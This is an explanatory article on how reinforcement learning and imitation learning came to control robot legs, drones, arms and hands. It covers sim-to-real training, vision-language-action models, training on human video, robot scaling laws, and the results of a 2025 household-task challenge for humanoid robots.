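Two legs are harder to balance on than four. Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, got Cassie, a two-legged robot developed at Oregon State University, to climb real stairs without cameras. They took a training program for flat ground and added random stair-like terrain to the simulator, without changing the reward.

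The same year, Cassie covered 5 km outdoors on Oregon State University's campus on one battery charge. The university's *Cassie the robot* gives the time as 53 minutes and 3 seconds, including about six and a half minutes of resets after two falls. An overheated computer caused one fall, and a command to turn too fast caused the other. The policy controlled the legs, but a person appears to have steered, according to Crowe (2021) in *Watch a Cassie bipedal robot complete a 5K*.

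Jonathan Hurst, who led Cassie's development, believes this was the first time a two-legged robot had used reinforcement learning to control its running outdoors. Five years later, he recalled in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026): "Maybe there were only six people in the robotics community" who were astonished that the method could control a robot at all.

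Hurst was exaggerating, since the first two ANYmal papers had already appeared in a leading robotics journal. But the run understandably made little impression. Crowe wrote that it paled beside some of the feats of Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid that jumped, danced and did parkour using movements engineers had planned in advance. Cassie's run was slow, but it was new because people had designed so little of it by hand. Videos didn't show this, so someone who judged the two methods by them in 2021 would have picked the wrong one.

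### Drones that beat champions

Drone racing pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on the drone, and fly through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km per hour. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built an autonomous racer called Swift and raced it against three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

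Swift's policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units. Its reward at each step is

reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping the gate in view + smooth commands − crash penalty

The drone earned reward for keeping the gate in view because it used the gates to work out where it was. One hundred simulated drones flew 100 million steps in 50 minutes on a workstation. The team then flew the first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds and measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They built those differences into the simulator, rather than randomizing the drone's mechanics, and trained for another 20 million steps.

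Kaufmann and colleagues compared this method with others in simulation. With perfect information and simplified physics, a model-based program that follows a precomputed best path flew the fastest lap. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate, neither that program nor a learned policy trained with ordinary domain randomization could complete a lap. Winning the races therefore depended as much on the measured errors as on learning, and the team had needed an external motion-tracking system around the track to collect them.

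Swift also used conventional programs. One estimated the drone's motion from its camera and inertial sensors, and a Kalman filter corrected that estimate using a map of the track and the gates that a neural network detected. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for an expert pilot, though its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as the pilot's. A change in lighting could make Swift fail, and it was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep racing if the drone still flies. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

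### When did Boston Dynamics change its mind?

Boston Dynamics, the sceptics' favourite example of what engineers could do without learning, added reinforcement learning to Spot's standard walking software in 2024, with release 4.0. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains how. Spot had used model predictive control, which predicts the robot's next movements from equations and picks the best command. The software took under a millisecond to evaluate dozens of such controllers, each with its own plan for where to step, and a scoring program chose among them. Spot typically went hundreds of hours between falls, but running so many controllers took a lot of computing, and changing the scoring program to fix one kind of fall could cause others.

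A learned policy took over the strategic part of controlling Boston Dynamics' Spot, and the model-based controller still handled the rest. Spot no longer had to run many controllers in parallel. Raibert's forecast at MIT that learning would first help at the boundaries between controllers was a good one. The company trained the policy on more than a million simulations and tested it on its own robots, which together run for over 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell, engineers recreated the fall in simulation, if they could, and added it to the training or the tests. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery ground, but gives no figure.

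In February 2025 Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a partnership with the RAI Institute, formerly the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, to train the new electric version of its humanoid robot Atlas by reinforcement learning. A month later the RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) showed Atlas copying recorded human movements. Each manoeuvre took about 150 million simulator runs to learn and then worked on the robot without further training. Boston Dynamics still uses model-based control in the system through which people steer Atlas to record demonstrations, according to its *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*.

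### Records and soccer in 2026

On 19 April 2026, a Lightning humanoid robot, built by the Chinese phone company Honor, finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That is about 7 metres per second, faster than the human world record. The previous year's winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes. The Lightning robot also crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again.

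Only 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. All the robots ran on a closed course that their teams had rehearsed, with support crews behind them, and the autonomous ones followed a pre-mapped route. Alan Fern, who worked on Cassie, told Scientific American that this was a specialised kind of autonomy, like a car keeping to its lane. He would have been more interested in a robot that could find its way through an unfamiliar, crowded market. Rodney Brooks called the race a publicity stunt, arguing that the robots had not shown they could run safely among people.

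At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on 26 August, a robot set a sprint record by running 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The winner and several other robots crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff sprayed some of the machines on the ground with fire extinguishers. Almost all the runners left on stretchers. Smaller robots were slower, with a best time of 11.98 seconds in their class, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Over 1,500 metres, the winning time dropped from 6 minutes 34 seconds at the previous Games to 2 minutes 22 seconds.

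Soccer is harder for a robot than running down a straight track, because it has to stay upright while it controls a ball and responds to an opponent. In September 2026 the company Skild AI showed a humanoid playing against people and other robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) explains that the company's model first practised dribbling and kicking in simulation, with a separate reward and a human example for each drill. It then played more than 140 years' worth of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, with scoring goals as the objective. During training it learned to tackle, shield the ball and get up after a fall, without a separate reward for each tactic in the matches.

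At the speed Rudin's 2021 workstation simulated walking, the 140 years of experience would take only about three weeks, although a soccer match between humanoids is harder to simulate. Skild has not published the computing time or fully explained how it moved from simulation to real robots.

Four-legged robots have also become more versatile. In 2019 Hwangbo's team needed a separate network for each skill. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), one policy running on the robot's own computer handles stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches, and switches between skills by itself. The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second while dropping from obstacles.

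### How much was learning, and how much was hardware?

Miller and colleagues separated the effect of software from that of hardware by running a learned policy on Spot without changing its legs or motors. The robot ran at 5.2 metres per second, more than three times its top speed under the standard controller. The motors were evidently capable of far more than the standard controller used. Some of the difference may come from caution, since Boston Dynamics designed that controller to avoid falls at customers' sites, not to maximise speed. The factor of three is therefore better evidence of Spot's unused capacity than of the gap between the best learned and the best model-based control.

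Learning's advantage can be much smaller where engineers have also worked hard to make model-based controllers fast. On the Mini Cheetah, the two kinds of controller reached nearly the same speed. Learning had a far bigger advantage in the tests of ANYmal on rough ground, because the older controllers often failed completely. On this evidence, learning has done more to keep robots on their feet in conditions that nobody modelled than to raise their top speed on a flat track.

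Interconnects notes that the laboratory that developed ANYmal's learned controllers also helped build the robot, and may have improved the hardware in ways that made learning easier. Such improvements could explain some of the progress from one year to the next, but not the results of comparisons on the same machine.

The Beijing records depended more on engineering than on advances in learning. Fern thinks that training in simulation, the technique behind Cassie's run, probably underlies robots like Lightning too, but he sees no scientific advance in how they run. He credits the improvement since 2025 to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Many of the previous year's robots had broken down, and the new ones held together. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, points to better cooling. Motors could already run fast over short distances but overheated over long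 ones, and Honor solved this with a liquid cooling system adapted from its phones. The fastest robots also had very large hip and knee motors and light shins and feet, which lose less energy each time a foot hits the ground.

Money increased the number of attempts. The half marathon grew from about 20 teams to more than 100 in a year, and Hurst says that teams around the world now reproduce Cassie's method at a fraction of the cost. Training also now takes little time or hardware. NVIDIA reports that it trained a walking policy for Spot in about four hours on a single graphics card. Computing hardware is therefore part of the explanation, along with the motors, because the millions of trials would still be a serious obstacle without fast graphics processors.

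Better motors and better learning also make each other more useful. Hwangbo's fastest policy used all the torque (40 newton-metres) and joint speed that ANYmal's motors allowed. The planning programs of the time could not do this reliably because they did not account for those limits. When a company fits a stronger motor, its engineers can change the limits in the simulator and train again instead of spending months redesigning a controller. By 2026 learning had made running on two legs a routine engineering problem, and most of that year's improvement in robots' record times probably came from cooling, motors and sturdier construction.

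## How did learning come to control arms and hands?

Most of the robots that now fold towels and clear tables learned from recordings of people steering a robot or doing the job with their own hands, whereas most walking policies are trained in a simulator. Roboticists settled on recordings only after trying long periods of practice on real arms and very large amounts of practice in simulation.

### Why simulators helped legs more than hands

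A walking robot mainly touches the ground, which mostly stays in place, and ANYmal could cross mud that nobody had simulated. But a robot hand has to move or otherwise change the object it touches, so the simulator must model the object accurately as well as the robot.

Contact is hard to simulate. Whether a plug slides into a socket or jams can depend on a fraction of a millimetre and on the friction between the two surfaces, and most simulators simplify both. Soft materials are harder still. Six numbers describe a box's position and orientation, but a simulator has to track many points on a crumpled towel and may still not match real fabric. An ordinary kitchen also holds hundreds of different objects, and somebody would have to model each kind.

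The reward is a problem too. Rudin's nine reward terms worked on every terrain because the task was always to move at a given speed in a given direction. No similar command covers both making a bed and emptying a dishwasher. Engineers would need a new simulated scene and a new reward for each chore, and such rewards can go wrong, as when Irpan's simulated hand tipped a block over instead of lifting it. A hand also depends on cameras far more than legs do, and simulated pictures look different from real ones.

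### From grasping robots to pooled recordings

Google first tried having real robots practice grasping. *Deep Learning for Robots* (Levine, 2016) described 14 arms that picked office and household objects out of clutter. At first they grasped at random. Each day the team used the latest attempts to train a network that predicted, from a camera image and a possible motor command, whether a grasp would succeed. The next day the arms made the movements the network rated best, repeatedly correcting them as the hand approached the object.

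The arms made more than 800,000 attempts in about 3,000 robot-hours, or nine days of continuous running for each arm. A rich company could afford the number of physical trials that had worried the sceptics, but the resulting system still failed on 18 per cent of its first 30 picks. A version that looked once and then reached without looking again failed on 34 per cent.

OpenAI took training in simulation further than anyone else. In 2019 it used a heavily randomized simulation to train a human-like robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube reported their positions. The hand solved the cube 60 per cent of the time when 15 turns were enough, and 20 per cent of the time from the hardest scrambles. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, compared with 34 days for Rudin's walking policy,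 and the resulting policy was for one rigid object of known shape.

By mid-2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said the company made much faster progress in fields where it had plenty of data. OpenAI was acting on an argument that sceptics had also made.

In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford built ALOHA, a teleoperation system that cost about $20,000. A person moves one pair of small arms and a second pair copies the motion. From about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot learned to slot in a battery and open a small plastic cup, succeeding 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The same year, Cheng Chi and colleagues published Diffusion Policy, which used the method behind image generators to produce robot movements.

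Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023 with RT-2. To build it, the company took a network that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it further to write out robot movements as strings of numbers. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor.

Laboratories also began to pool their recordings. *OpenWAM* (2026) uses 49 manipulation datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pool, and counts 1.3 million recorded movements in them. These total only 1,911 hours, or about five seconds per movement.

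### Inside a vision-language-action model

The model receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and usually the robot's joint positions. It splits each image into small patches and the instruction into words or pieces of words, then turns each of these into a list of numbers. A large network pretrained on images and text relates these lists to one another. Because of its pretraining, the network can already link the word "cup" to the patches that show one, including kinds of cup that appear in no robot recording.

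The output is a short run of movements called an action chunk. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical format. Each hand gets three numbers for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open, so two hands need 16 numbers per step. A chunk has 32 steps, or 512 numbers. In the paper's simulated tests, the robot carries out the first 24 steps, takes new images and plans again. Planning in chunks keeps the motion smooth and reduces the number of decisions where the robot can make an error, but the robot reacts late if something moves during a chunk.

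A network that predicted the most likely chunk would work poorly, because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a glass on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would hit the glass. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one plausible movement.

π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching. In training, the program mixes a recorded chunk with random noise, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

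mixture = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × recorded chunk

The network sees the mixture, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference

recorded chunk − noise

which is the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and takes ten small steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If a number starts at −0.6 and the right value is 0.2, the predicted direction is 0.8, and each step adds 0.08. With the glass, the first steps point somewhere between the two routes. But as soon as the mixture leans slightly to the left, the left-hand recordings become the better match, and the later steps carry it further that way. Diffusion works in much the same fashion, except that the network usually learns to estimate the noise so that the program can remove it a little at a time.

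Some models still represent movements as text-like symbols. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence published FAST, a more compact encoding of this kind, and reported that it made training five times faster.

Large networks are slow, which matters when a hand is closing on something. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, split its first Helix model in two. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* explains that a vision-language model interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second, while a smaller network sends commands to the 35 joints of the upper body 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added for balance and posture, that runs 1,000 times a second. This network learned by copying over 1,000 hours of human motion in a simulator with more than 200,000 parallel environments, so the same robot uses the simulation training used for walking to control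 its body and recorded data to control its hands.

### What each kind of data adds

Physical Intelligence measured the contribution of different data with π0.5, a model from April 2025 that controls a wheeled robot with arms and can tidy kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. Its researchers trained several versions, leaving out one kind of data each time. Physical Intelligence gives these results, in per cent:

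| Training data | Success, familiar objects | Followed the instruction, familiar objects | Followed the instruction, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| Without images and text from the web | 82 | 86 | 80 |
| Without older recordings from other robots | 67 | 74 | 67 |
| Without recordings of fixed arms in many homes | 57 | 66 | 33 |

Leaving out the web data made almost no difference with familiar objects, but it lowered the score by 14 points when the instruction involved something new. Recordings from other robots mattered for everything. The most valuable came from fixed arms in many different homes, even though the test robot could drive around. Robots of the same type as the test robot supplied only about 400 hours of recordings.

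These results weaken Irpan's argument that learned robot skills could not be reused. Physical Intelligence now sells the kind of shared starting point he found missing, similar to ImageNet for pictures. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies fine-tune its latest models by uploading recordings from their own robots. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company also reported that a later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller arms.

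Pretrained robot models still depend heavily on fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues ran π0.5 in RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks, on a robot the model had not trained on. Without fine-tuning it succeeded 1 per cent of the time, and four other models that accepted the robot's controls never succeeded. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, π0.5 scores 71 per cent under normal conditions after training on 50 demonstrations per task. A pretrained model apparently has a good deal of usable skill that it can't apply to a new robot until it has trained on demonstrations of how that robot moves.

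Imitation alone also limits a robot to roughly what its demonstrators did. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning in a model called π\*0.6. The robot attempts the task, and a person corrects it when it goes wrong. A second network, similar to the critic in ANYmal's training, learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than predicted. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved failures and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The robots still practice in the real world, as they did in 2016, but they start with most of the skill and need far fewer attempts.

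Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (March 2025) followed the same general plan, with Gemini 2.0 as the pretrained model. The company reported that Gemini Robotics scored more than twice as high as other leading models on a broad set of tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings.

Generalist, an American start-up, has focused on collecting recordings of physical work. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that the collection passed 500,000 hours in 2026, and that average success on several simple tasks rose from 64 per cent with one model to 99 per cent with the next. The following model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. In one test, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept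 with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

### Learning from videos of people

Teleoperation is slow and needs a robot for every operator, whereas anyone with a head-mounted camera can record themselves washing dishes. But human hands differ from grippers in shape and movement, and home videos don't include motor commands.

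*Open-HumanWAM* explains one way to bridge the gap. Ma's team collected 50,000 hours of first-person video, most of it from the internet, in which software had estimated the position of each wrist. They converted all the positions to the same camera-based coordinates and turned the distance between thumb and index finger into a gripper setting:

gripper opening = (distance − closed distance) ÷ (open distance − closed distance)

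The gap between a person's fingertips is converted to a gripper opening. If the fingertips are 10 cm apart when open and 2 cm apart when closed, a 6 cm gap becomes 0.5, a half-open gripper. The model first generates a few frames of video showing what should happen next, then works out the movements that would produce them. Researchers call this a world-action model, and it builds on a video generator instead of a model that answers questions about images.

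Pretraining on video of people at work was much more useful when it included estimates of their hand movements. A model pretrained to predict only the video, then fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, succeeded in about 13 per cent of simulated trials with unfamiliar backgrounds. When hand movements were supplied for half of the same video, the success rate rose to 35 per cent.

Ma and colleagues then tested the approach on a real two-armed robot with four jobs: stacking paper cups, folding a towel, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. They fine-tuned two models on the same 50 demonstrations per job, one with the human-video pretraining and one without. In the familiar setting, the pretrained model succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and the other in 23. After the team changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, the pretrained model succeeded 27 times and the other once.

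It is less clear how much robot data a model needs before human video becomes useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, from Physical Intelligence (2025), mixed human recordings into the training of models already trained on varying amounts of robot data. The human recordings helped only when the earlier training had covered enough places, tasks and kinds of robot. Above that point, they nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. The paper's explanation is that varied training leads the network to represent a human hand and a robot's gripper in similar ways.

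Ma's first model used no robot data until fine-tuning, and human video still helped it greatly. The two results are compatible if careful alignment of the hand positions, or a large quantity of video, can partly replace the varied robot data that Physical Intelligence used. Results from a second model by Ma's team suggest that robot data still matters for difficult jobs. That model learned from 14,600 hours of robot recordings and 45,900 hours of human video. It succeeded in 19 per cent of trials on ten hard tasks when human clips made up three quarters of the training, and in 27 per cent when the team trained it on equal numbers of human and robot clips.

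### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest test of human video on a real robot came from Figure. On 17 September 2026 the company announced Helix 2.5, which it had tried in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without having collected data in any of them. Earlier versions had trained on recordings from the places where the robot would work.

Helix 2.5 first trained on Index, a collection of recordings that people make of their own daily activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week and that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recording every second. At that rate, it adds about 50,000 hours a day, as much as Ma's entire collection, and would match the 1,911 hours from Open X-Embodiment in under an hour. Figure then fine-tuned a separate version for each of three chores, using demonstrations from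 other places, so the robot had learned to fold towels but had not seen these towels or rooms.

The rules were strict. A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole job within a time limit, and any intervention for safety made it a failure. Figure also ran a control with the same design and the same chore training but no Index pretraining. A Korean forum post, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reproduces the results:

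| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is unusually good evidence because the two models differed only in whether they were pretrained on people's recordings, which raised success about sevenfold. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese site ifanr (爱范儿), adds that the evaluation was blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of the pretraining data. Figure also trained Helix 2.5 on Index from random numbers, instead of starting from a vision-language model as it had with the previous version. If that also works for harder instructions, the images and text that gave vision-language-action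 models their name may be replaceable, at least for chores that the robot has been fine-tuned to do.

*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园 [GeekPark], 2026) collected critical reactions from Figure's competitors. Tony Zhao, the ALOHA researcher who now runs Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that the numbers proved imitation learning can't generalise.

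Ensslen's conclusion is too strong. The robot did fail by his definition of "generalise", which is to work in a new place every time. But it could not have made 94 beds in homes it had never entered without some ability to generalise.

Zhao's complaint is about reliability, but Figure's success rates look low partly because of how it counted. Sunday's own system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99 per cent, with each garment counted as a separate trial, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. If each item had the same independent chance of success, Figure's 62 per cent for four towels would mean about 89 per cent per towel, and its 40 per cent for 14 toys would mean about 94 per cent per toy. Sunday's rate would give about 96 per cent for four garments in a row. Figure's robot was still less reliable per item, but it was working in unfamiliar homes with towels it hadn't seen,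 so the two results don't show whose method is better.

Robots that have had no training on a specific task do much worse. Ma and colleagues tested their second model on 20 tasks with a real wheeled robot, ten trials each, with no demonstrations of those tasks. A picture showed the robot what the finished job should look like. It succeeded in 61 of 200 trials and failed all ten attempts to open a hardback book. Scores on single tasks were erratic. Versions trained on increasing amounts of human video lifted a block in 8, 7 and 3 trials out of ten. Ten trials are too few to say much about any one task, and many robotics papers use no more than that.

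### Does performance keep rising with more data?

Large language models attracted investment partly because their error falls along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase, so a company can estimate how well a larger model will perform before paying for it. Several groups now report similar curves, called scaling laws, for robots, though the groups measure quite different things.

The best evidence on real robots is about how variety in the training data affects performance. Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran the resulting policies about 15,000 times, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. Performance rose with the number of different places and objects in the data, roughly following a power law, a smooth curve with shrinking gains. Extra demonstrations in the same setting soon added little.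 The experiments covered a few narrow tasks.

As models train on more hours of human video, the most regular improvement is in their prediction error. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that their error in predicting human hand movements fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the hours. Average task completion on real robots also rose, from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. Figure trained on four amounts of data, each double the last, and used the first three results to predict the fourth. The prediction was off by only 0.54 per cent of the total change. But Figure's curve measures how well the model predicts the next movement, and the company has published the number of chores completed for only two amounts of Index data, none and all of it.

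Ma and colleagues fitted a curve to completed tasks, but in simulation:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(hours of human video)

In their first design, each tenfold increase in video added 15.9 percentage points (*b*) on tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds. A better design started higher and improved more slowly, from 49 per cent with 100 hours of video to 73 per cent with 50,000, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. Results in familiar surroundings hardly changed, because the robot demonstrations had already taught the model most of what those tests required.

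They also compared collections of equal length with more or less variety. Success rose faster when the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours than when it stayed fixed, and the team concluded that variety and hours should grow together. But both series ended with the same 5,000-hour collection, so the faster rise mainly means that small collections with few tasks and scenes did worse than equally small ones with many. This agrees with what Lin found on real robots.

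Ma's team tested three amounts of human video on their real robot and did not fit a curve to the results. The model succeeded in 40 of 200 trials with robot data alone, 52 with 15,900 hours of human video added, and 61 with 45,900 hours. The overall rise is probably real, but the increase from 52 to 61 is small enough to be chance. None of these human-video studies used a curve of completed tasks to predict how a real robot would do with more data and then tested that prediction.

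Forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line like Ma's can't continue for ever, since no robot can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found a different shape in three tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a peg in a hole. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The amount of data needed rose steeply with the precision the task required.

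The straight line and the power law can both pass through Ma's two end points, 49 per cent success at 100 hours and 73 per cent at 50,000. At 50 million hours, the straight line predicts almost no failures, while the power law predicts failure about 13 per cent of the time. At the rate Fox reports, Figure would collect that much in less than three years.

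## What happened to fifteen household tasks chosen to stretch current methods?

Few sceptics of robot learning named a task and a date, so most of their predictions are hard to score. The roboticist Benjie Holson was more precise in his September 2025 blog post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He listed what he thought robots trained on demonstrations could not do, set fifteen household tasks that he expected to need more than such training, and promised a medal to the first robot to do each one.

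He was reacting to videos of robots folding laundry. They impressed him, but he thought folding happened to suit existing methods, so success with towels was a poor guide to how a robot would do with keys or peanut butter.

### Four limits

These robots usually learned one activity from hundreds of teleoperated recordings, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Holson saw four limits, though he knew of exceptions to each. The operator had no good way to feel the forces at the robot's wrists, and the robot could do no better than its operator. Operators also struggled to do more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. Robot hands had nothing like the dense touch sensors of human hands. Finally, he guessed from videos that the robots were accurate to only 1 to 3 cm.

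He knew the trouble with robot fingers firsthand. In 2008 he worked on a robot that had a hand capable of moving in 22 independent ways on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other. When he controlled it remotely, he used the gripper for most tasks.

Folding a towel avoids all four limits. It takes little force and a simple pinch, a camera can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. Holson chose tasks without these advantages, in five events with three levels of difficulty each.

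| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | What it was meant to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever | Force; use of the whole body |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt | Finger control |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key | Force, finger control, precision |
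| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange | Finger control, touch, force, precision |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan | Hands that survive water |

Holson gave a reason for nearly every choice. Using a spray bottle takes one strong finger that moves separately from the others. To spread peanut butter, a robot has to pick up a knife and shift its grip until it can push hard. In the key task, the robot starts with a ring of at least two keys in its palm and has to work the right one into position without putting the ring down. Holson did not link the need for touch to any single task, but people probably rely on it most when they rub a thin plastic bag between their fingertips to open it.

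An uncut video at normal speed had to show the robot working autonomously, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The rules allowed wheels but not a machine built only for peeling oranges. After the first winner, a challenger could claim the title by being at least 25 per cent faster.

### What did he expect, and when?

The original post gave timelines for only two tasks. Holson expected a robot to get through the door with the round knob by December 2025, and IHMC Robotics, a research group in Florida, had done it in 18 seconds by 16 October. He thought the dress shirt was three to ten years away, because buttons are very hard and the robot would need a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit inside a sleeve.

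His schedule for the other tasks comes from *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a Scientific American interview he gave after the results were in. He recalled expecting robots to complete some of the bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. His recollection is weaker evidence than a published date, and the timing he recalled for the hardest tasks doesn't fit what he had written about the shirt. Both of his written dates have held up so far. His bigger mistake was about what the other tasks would require.

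### Eleven tasks in three months

Physical Intelligence published the main response, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, on 22 December 2025. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, one of its vision-language-action models, separately for each task and showed its robots doing eleven of the fifteen, including the pull door, the key and the greasy pan. Most tasks took under nine hours of recordings, and the sock took about eight. The company said that this had not been a focused research project and that most of the work was collecting data.

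One of the eleven was the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that this broke the rules and did not count it as a success. With the door that IHMC had opened and a pair of socks that Sunday Robotics' robot had rolled up, robots had now done twelve of the fifteen tasks. The key task was done in an easier form than Holson had asked for.

On average, the policies succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and completed 72 per cent of the task. If a success counts as 100 per cent progress, the failed attempts got about 42 per cent of the way. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no pretraining on robot data, which never succeeded at any task and averaged 9 per cent progress. Nine hours of recordings were enough only because the company had already trained its model on much other robot data.

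*Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, reproduces Holson's account of his errors. He had thought that wiping glass and spreading peanut butter needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed hands with many fingers, and that a robot had to be built for water to clean its own gripper. He wrote that he "was wrong on all those counts"; the company had used only cameras and pincers.

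He was mostly right in describing the robots but wrong about what such robots could do. The winning robots still had no force sensors, and their hands still did little more than open and close. Learning did not work well for walking until fast simulation was available, but most of these tasks turned out to need only more recordings from much the same kind of machine.

His reason for doubting the dress shirt task proved more accurate. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve.

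### How a camera can stand in for a force sensor

Holson had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would need force sensing. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had none. He told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist, very close to the fingers, lets a robot "kind of see forces" from the way things bend and squash.

A soft fingertip behaves roughly like a spring:

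force = stiffness × distance squashed

Suppose a rubber fingertip deforms by 1 mm for every 2 newtons of force. If the camera shows that it has deformed by 3 mm, the robot is pressing with about 6 newtons. Nobody has to program this calculation. When a robot spreads peanut butter, its camera shows the knife bending and the bread sinking beneath it, and the recordings show how the operator responded. The operators had no force readings either, so they must have judged largely by sight. If a person can do a job that way through the robot's cameras, the pictures contain enough information for a policy to learn it.

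Cameras are also cheaper than traditional force sensors. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia puts the parts for a camera at about $12 and a traditional force sensor at a couple of thousand dollars.

But this only works if something visibly gives way, the camera has a clear view of it, and there is time to react. A screw that is almost tight looks much like one that is fully tight. The team that won the power-tool contest at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 faced this problem, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026). Its autonomous robot used vision to line up the screwdriver to within 0.1 mm, then monitored the turning force to decide when to stop.

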